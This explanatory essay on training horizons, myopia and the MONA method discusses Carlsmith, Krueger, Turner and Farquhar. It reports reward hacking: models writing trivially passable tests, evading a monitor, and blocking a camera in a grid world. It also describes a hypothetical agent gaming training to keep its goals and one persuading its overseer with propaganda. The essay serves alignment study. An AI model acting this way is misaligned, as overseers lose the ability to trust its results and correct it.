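Designers can be wrong about the credit span of their own training. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* distinguishes two meanings of the word. The *intuitive episode* is a natural unit that designers choose, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action over which training directly pressures the model to optimise. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months but can't be longer, because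 no update could have depended on anything later.

The training horizon can also be longer than the intuitive episode. A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a text, so the intuitive episode might be a single prediction. Training also rewards the model for preparing at one token for later predictions. This happens because a transformer, the usual design for these models, reuses its internal results from earlier tokens when it predicts later ones, so training on an error at a later token also changes how the model processes the earlier text.

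Carlsmith's other example is an agent that makes one choice a day. It can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent that always gives collects 10 points a day, and an agent that always takes collects 1. If the designers call each day an episode, will training teach the agent to give?

Whether the training horizon sets how far ahead a system plans depends on the algorithm. Suppose an agent chooses each day to give or take, and its reward that day is 10 points if it gave the day before, plus 1 point if it takes. Taking adds 1 point to the same day's reward whatever the agent did the day before, so a policy gradient method that credits each action only with that day's reward makes taking more likely. The agent ends up getting 1 point a day instead of the 10 it would get by always giving. Carlsmith warns that, for at least some algorithms, a trade between days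 that increases total reward need not be reinforced overall, even if the agent understands the trade.

### Cooperation at a discount of 0

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) turns this kind of choice into a test. An agent plays each round of a prisoner's dilemma against its past self and is meant to pursue only the present reward. It passes if it consistently defects and fails if it cooperates, because cooperation shows that it has responded to an incentive outside its intended horizon. Defection is the desired result because an agent that ignores future rewards also has no reason to change the conditions it will face later. A recommendation system that pursues future rewards, for instance, could improve its later results by making its users' tastes more predictable.

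Simple policy gradient agents learned to defect, but Q-learning agents did so less reliably. Carlsmith reproduces results for five agents. Three learned to defect, and two cooperated almost 90% of the time.

The daily choice between taking 1 point and giving 10 shows how a Q-learner can come to cooperate without looking ahead. With a gamma of 0, and no view of what it did yesterday, the agent keeps a running average of the reward for each action. If it has mostly been giving, the average for giving is close to 10, because most days of giving follow another day of giving. Taking once brings 11 points, which looks better, but if the agent starts to take every day, its reward drops to 1 and the average for taking soon falls below the stored average for giving. The agent then goes back to giving. If it has mostly been taking, it gets 1 point for taking and 0 for an occasional gift, so it keeps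 taking. The algorithm can settle into either habit, depending on its settings and first estimates.

An *outer loop* of training can also favour cooperation. In *population-based training*, many agents learn in parallel, and the algorithm occasionally replaces weaker agents with copies of stronger ones. The outer loop compares whole agents by their results, whereas gradient updates within an agent compare actions. It therefore favours an agent that always gives, which earns 10 points a day, over one that always takes, which earns less. Krueger and colleagues found that adding such a loop sometimes made both reinforcement learners and supervised learners fail their tests. In the supervised test, a prediction problem, the outer loop tuned the learning rate and judged each learner by its loss on the last step of an interval. A learner could therefore do well by making worse predictions earlier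 if that made the last one easier.

The outer loop, which selects among whole agents, may be much weaker than the gradient updates. *Non-myopia stories* (2023), an essay on ways that long-term goals might arise, describes a hypothetical group of 100 agents that are rewarded for the number of stamps they collect each day. Gradient descent updates them every 10 days, and every 50 days the 50 best replace the 50 worst. Each replacement depends only on which half an agent ranks in, while each gradient update adjusts all of the agent's weights. The essay points out that engineers do something similar when they try several training set-ups and keep the best. Nobody knows whether that selection is strong enough to matter.

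Researchers can weaken the incentive by *context swapping*. They train several learners at once and move them between copies of the environment after each step. In the daily choice, the 10 points an agent gives would then go to a different learner. The giver would take the loss and get nothing back, so neither its own averages nor a comparison between agents would favour giving.

### Does a trained system aim at its reward?

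If the credit span is exactly what the designers intended, a trained system that aimed to maximise the reward in the return would share that horizon. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a trained system probably won't have this aim. A later note limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press updates the robot's network, strengthening whatever in it led to that result, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, but no update has yet reinforced thoughts about the button. If the robot aims to clear up rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would gradually train it to care about buttons.

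One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. People mostly want things other than passing on their genes, even though evolution selected for that.

Paul Christiano, a researcher, was not convinced by the post. He replied that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the first approach over time. Lukas Finnveden added that reward and task completion nearly always differ a little. With human feedback, for example, a system can almost always get slightly more reward by working out which answer the person will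 rate highest.

Wei Dai suggested that an agent might begin to aim for higher reward if it receives its reward as an input. It might become curious about the number and consider trying to increase it. A small change to the weights that made it more willing to try would then raise its reward. Quintin Pope objected that policy gradients reinforce only actions the agent takes, so the agent would first have to try to increase the number on its own.

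If Christiano is right, the system should plan about as far ahead as the credit span, because aiming at rewards outside that span earns nothing extra. If Turner is right, the system aims at things like clean floors, and such aims don't include a discount factor. A robot trained with a credit span of at most a minute could learn to want the floor clean and still care whether it is clean next year. Turner's case is weaker for agents that plan using the reward function itself, which he treats as an exception, because they use the discount when calculating which action to take.

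Turner still considers the argument his most important of 2022. But he now expects the most capable systems to be language models with tools and other software around them, and doubts that the network by itself will have strong aims.

### Past the end of an episode

The discount factor weights later steps within an episode, but rewards in the next episode don't enter the return at all, however high gamma is. One argument for expecting a trained system to plan beyond the episode starts from this difference. Suppose an agent has learned to discount by 0.99 per step, and an event 30 steps away falls in the next episode. Training gives the event a weight of 0, but an agent that applies its usual discount gives it a weight of 0.74. As long as the simulator resets and nothing carries over, this agent behaves identically to one that ignores the next episode, so training updates can't favor one over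 the other. The difference appears only when someone uses the system in a world that doesn't reset.

The counterargument is that if an agent's actions can affect later episodes and it gives those episodes any weight, it will sometimes give up reward in the current one. Gradient descent should then reduce that weight to zero. This is plausible, but only if training includes choices where getting more reward in a later episode means getting less in the current one.

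*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on the difficulties of building short-sighted agents, describes a button that gives the agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 points in the next. An agent that maximises only the current episode's reward presses it, while one that applies a discount factor of 0.99 per step across the episode boundary refrains unless the loss is more than about 230 steps away. Policy gradients would reinforce pressing, since the loss doesn't count in the episode where the agent pressed the button.

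The button is a useful test, but an agent that cares only about the present step might still refrain from pressing it. It might have the short-term aim of never pressing buttons. It might also reason that its earlier selves think as it does, so if it refrains, they probably did too, which spared it the loss of 10 points. Or it might not know which step it is on. If the penalty instead applied to every agent after step 1,000, an agent that thought it had more than a 10% chance of being past that step would refrain.

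Simplicity may also favour long-term aims. *Non-myopia stories* compares the aim of collecting as many stamps as possible with the aim of collecting as many as possible before 11:59 tonight. The first needs no end date, so a network might learn it more easily. Carlsmith makes a similar point about an agent trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes. An agent that wants coins for all time could do just as well, and training would then not correct it.

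Evan Hubinger has proposed a way that a longer horizon could raise the training reward. In one version, an agent is rewarded for collecting stamps of any colour but wants only blue ones, so it passes up the others and gets less reward. If it came to care about blue stamps in the distant future, and understood that training would change its aims, it would have a reason to collect every colour now so that it would keep wanting blue. Its reward would rise, so gradient descent could favour the longer horizon. Gradient descent could also raise the reward just as much by correcting the preference for blue. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that lengthening the horizon may be the easier change, but that is speculation about which aims networks learn easily, and it assumes an agent that already understands its own training.

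The essay's author wrote in the comments that, as far as they knew, nobody had shown learners acting beyond their episodes without an outer loop. A reader pointed to Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners, and the author added a note about them to the essay. Those Q-learners are weak evidence for the arguments about aims, because they had no long-term goal and running averages can explain their behaviour.

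### Long horizons and power

Much of the concern about far-sighted systems comes from the idea that money, influence and staying switched on are useful for almost any long-term goal. Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version of this idea in 2021, proving that in tasks with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open.

An invented task shows where the discount factor enters. An agent can switch itself off for good or stay on. If it stays on, it passes through a corridor of 100 states and then chooses one of three final states, where it remains forever. Each state's reward, including that of being off, is a random number between 0 and 1. Near a gamma of 1, only the final states matter, and the best of the three beats being off with a probability of 3 in 4. At lower discounts, the rewards in the corridor count for more, and these are no better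 on average than being off. The probability that staying on is optimal works out as

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\,\gamma^{100}$$

| Discount factor | Share of reward functions for which staying on is best |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 59% |
| 0.999 | 73% |
| Approaching 1 | 75% |

With 99 final states instead of three, the last figure would be 99%, but the first would still be 50%. The theorems also depend on gamma. The broadest results compare the states or cycles where an agent can end up, and they require a gamma close to 1. A narrower result holds at every gamma, but only if the futures the agent keeps open include a step-by-step copy of the ones it gives up.

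These theorems concern optimal policies, which trained networks rarely learn, and they count reward functions regardless of which ones designers would choose. The discount in the theorems is also the one in whatever the agent actually maximises. By this argument, a training discount of 0.9 would make the agent less likely to seek power only if the agent's aims had a similar discount.

### Training one step at a time

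Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to limit the credit span without losing all foresight. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The algorithm credits each action only with its own immediate reward, which is the same as a gamma of 0. Part of that reward is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big]$$

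Here $r^I$ is the task's immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer must predict how useful the action will be without waiting to see the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through a plan that its designers would reject and that needs more than one step. With MONA, an action that prepares for a later hack gets no credit when the hack succeeds.

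In their main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google language model, solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for the problem, and another copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. It then wrote a program and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passed. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

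The rating had a tenth of the weight of the programming reward. Suppose, leaving out the penalties, that the model can write ten varied tests, of which its program passes 60%, or ten tests that all have the same answer, which any program giving that answer will pass:

| Tests | Rating | Share passed | Credit for writing them, ordinary training | Credit for writing them, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
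| Varied | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Same answer | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training rewards the model for writing the easy tests. MONA gives both kinds of tests the same credit, so it doesn't reinforce switching to the easy ones.

Over ten runs of each method, the models with ordinary training learned to write simple tests that their programs could easily pass. They achieved a higher training reward than the MONA models but did worse on a separate set of good tests. Both methods used the same rewards, and both groups of models tried the hack during training, so the difference came from how far back the algorithm passed the reward. In another experiment, where a monitor checked the model's work, ordinary training led to reward hacking that escaped the monitor, while MONA did not.

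Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon in a small grid world. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It gets 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step that doesn't put a box in. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. If the intended solution takes 10 moves and this hack takes 25, their total rewards are 0.91 and 1.77.

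The researchers took the approval from the values of a policy that behaved as intended. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step pushed in a single box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, agents with short horizons often failed at the task and needed a somewhat longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some intermediate horizon performed well without blocking the camera. Such a horizon cuts off completely after a chosen number of steps, unlike a discount factor.

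A longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward, though. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a three-step task in which an agent that optimises reward over one step gets a total of 91 and one that optimises over two steps gets −91, because the option with more reward over the first two steps has much less on the third.

### What it costs to rely on approval

Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the true value of each action under the best policy. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Real overseers will often know less than these results require. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, Move 37, that top players at first took for a mistake. MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo that move, because nobody would have approved of it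 in advance, whereas ordinary training needs only the result of the game.

Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They expected developers to be able to detect and correct most reward hacking in those systems, and proposed MONA for later systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

A more basic objection is that myopic training can still produce a system that plans ahead. *Non-myopia stories* credits this argument to Richard Ngo and gives the example of a model that adds features to a company's program. A person rewards each feature immediately, according to how many users it is likely to attract. The model can do well by predicting future users itself and choosing features accordingly. It has then learned to plan for the company's growth, even though its credit span is one step.

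The objection also has a mathematical form. For any approval function $M$ and any gamma below 1, we can define an ordinary reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Suppose the overseer gives an action an approval score of 8 and the best action in the next state a score of 9. At a gamma of 0.9, the reward is 8 − 0.9 × 9, or −0.1. The discounted value of the action is then −0.1 + 0.9 × 9, or 8, which equals its approval score. An agent that maximises this reward over a long horizon therefore chooses the same actions as one that maximises approval a step at a time. Shortening the horizon does nothing by itself, so any benefit has to come from how the overseer arrives at the approval.

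The results of MONA fit this conclusion. In one test, approval for a step was calculated by letting a frozen model finish the task and measuring the result. Reward hacking came back even though the agent still optimised only one step, because the agent learned to set up the hack for the frozen model to complete.

Defenders of myopic training argue that people's mistakes are less dangerous when they approve actions than when they write reward functions. Suppose a reward function wrongly gives 100 points for a state 50 steps away. At a gamma of 0.99, that error is worth about 60 points from the start, so the agent has a strong reason to head for that state. With approval-based training, the overseer would have to favour each of the 50 steps for the agent to get there, and would not approve steps that seemed pointless or harmful.

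That protection is weaker if the agent can influence the overseer. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts another of Ngo's examples, in which an agent plans a novel containing pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who reads the propaganda may be persuaded and approve, while one who doesn't read it is less able to judge the novel's effects and may approve only actions with obvious, immediate benefits. Farquhar and colleagues agree that an agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer about the current step. MONA removes only the incentive to prepare to mislead the overseer later.

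Training a system to optimise each step separately doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. They therefore advise choosing steps small enough that an overseer can evaluate each one and no single step can do unacceptable harm. They don't know how small the steps would have to be for a system far more capable than people.

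Language models also keep habits from their earlier training, which includes text by people who plan years ahead. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that if a model is asked to run a business like a particular entrepreneur, it might adopt that person's long-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that a model with an established "character" may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.
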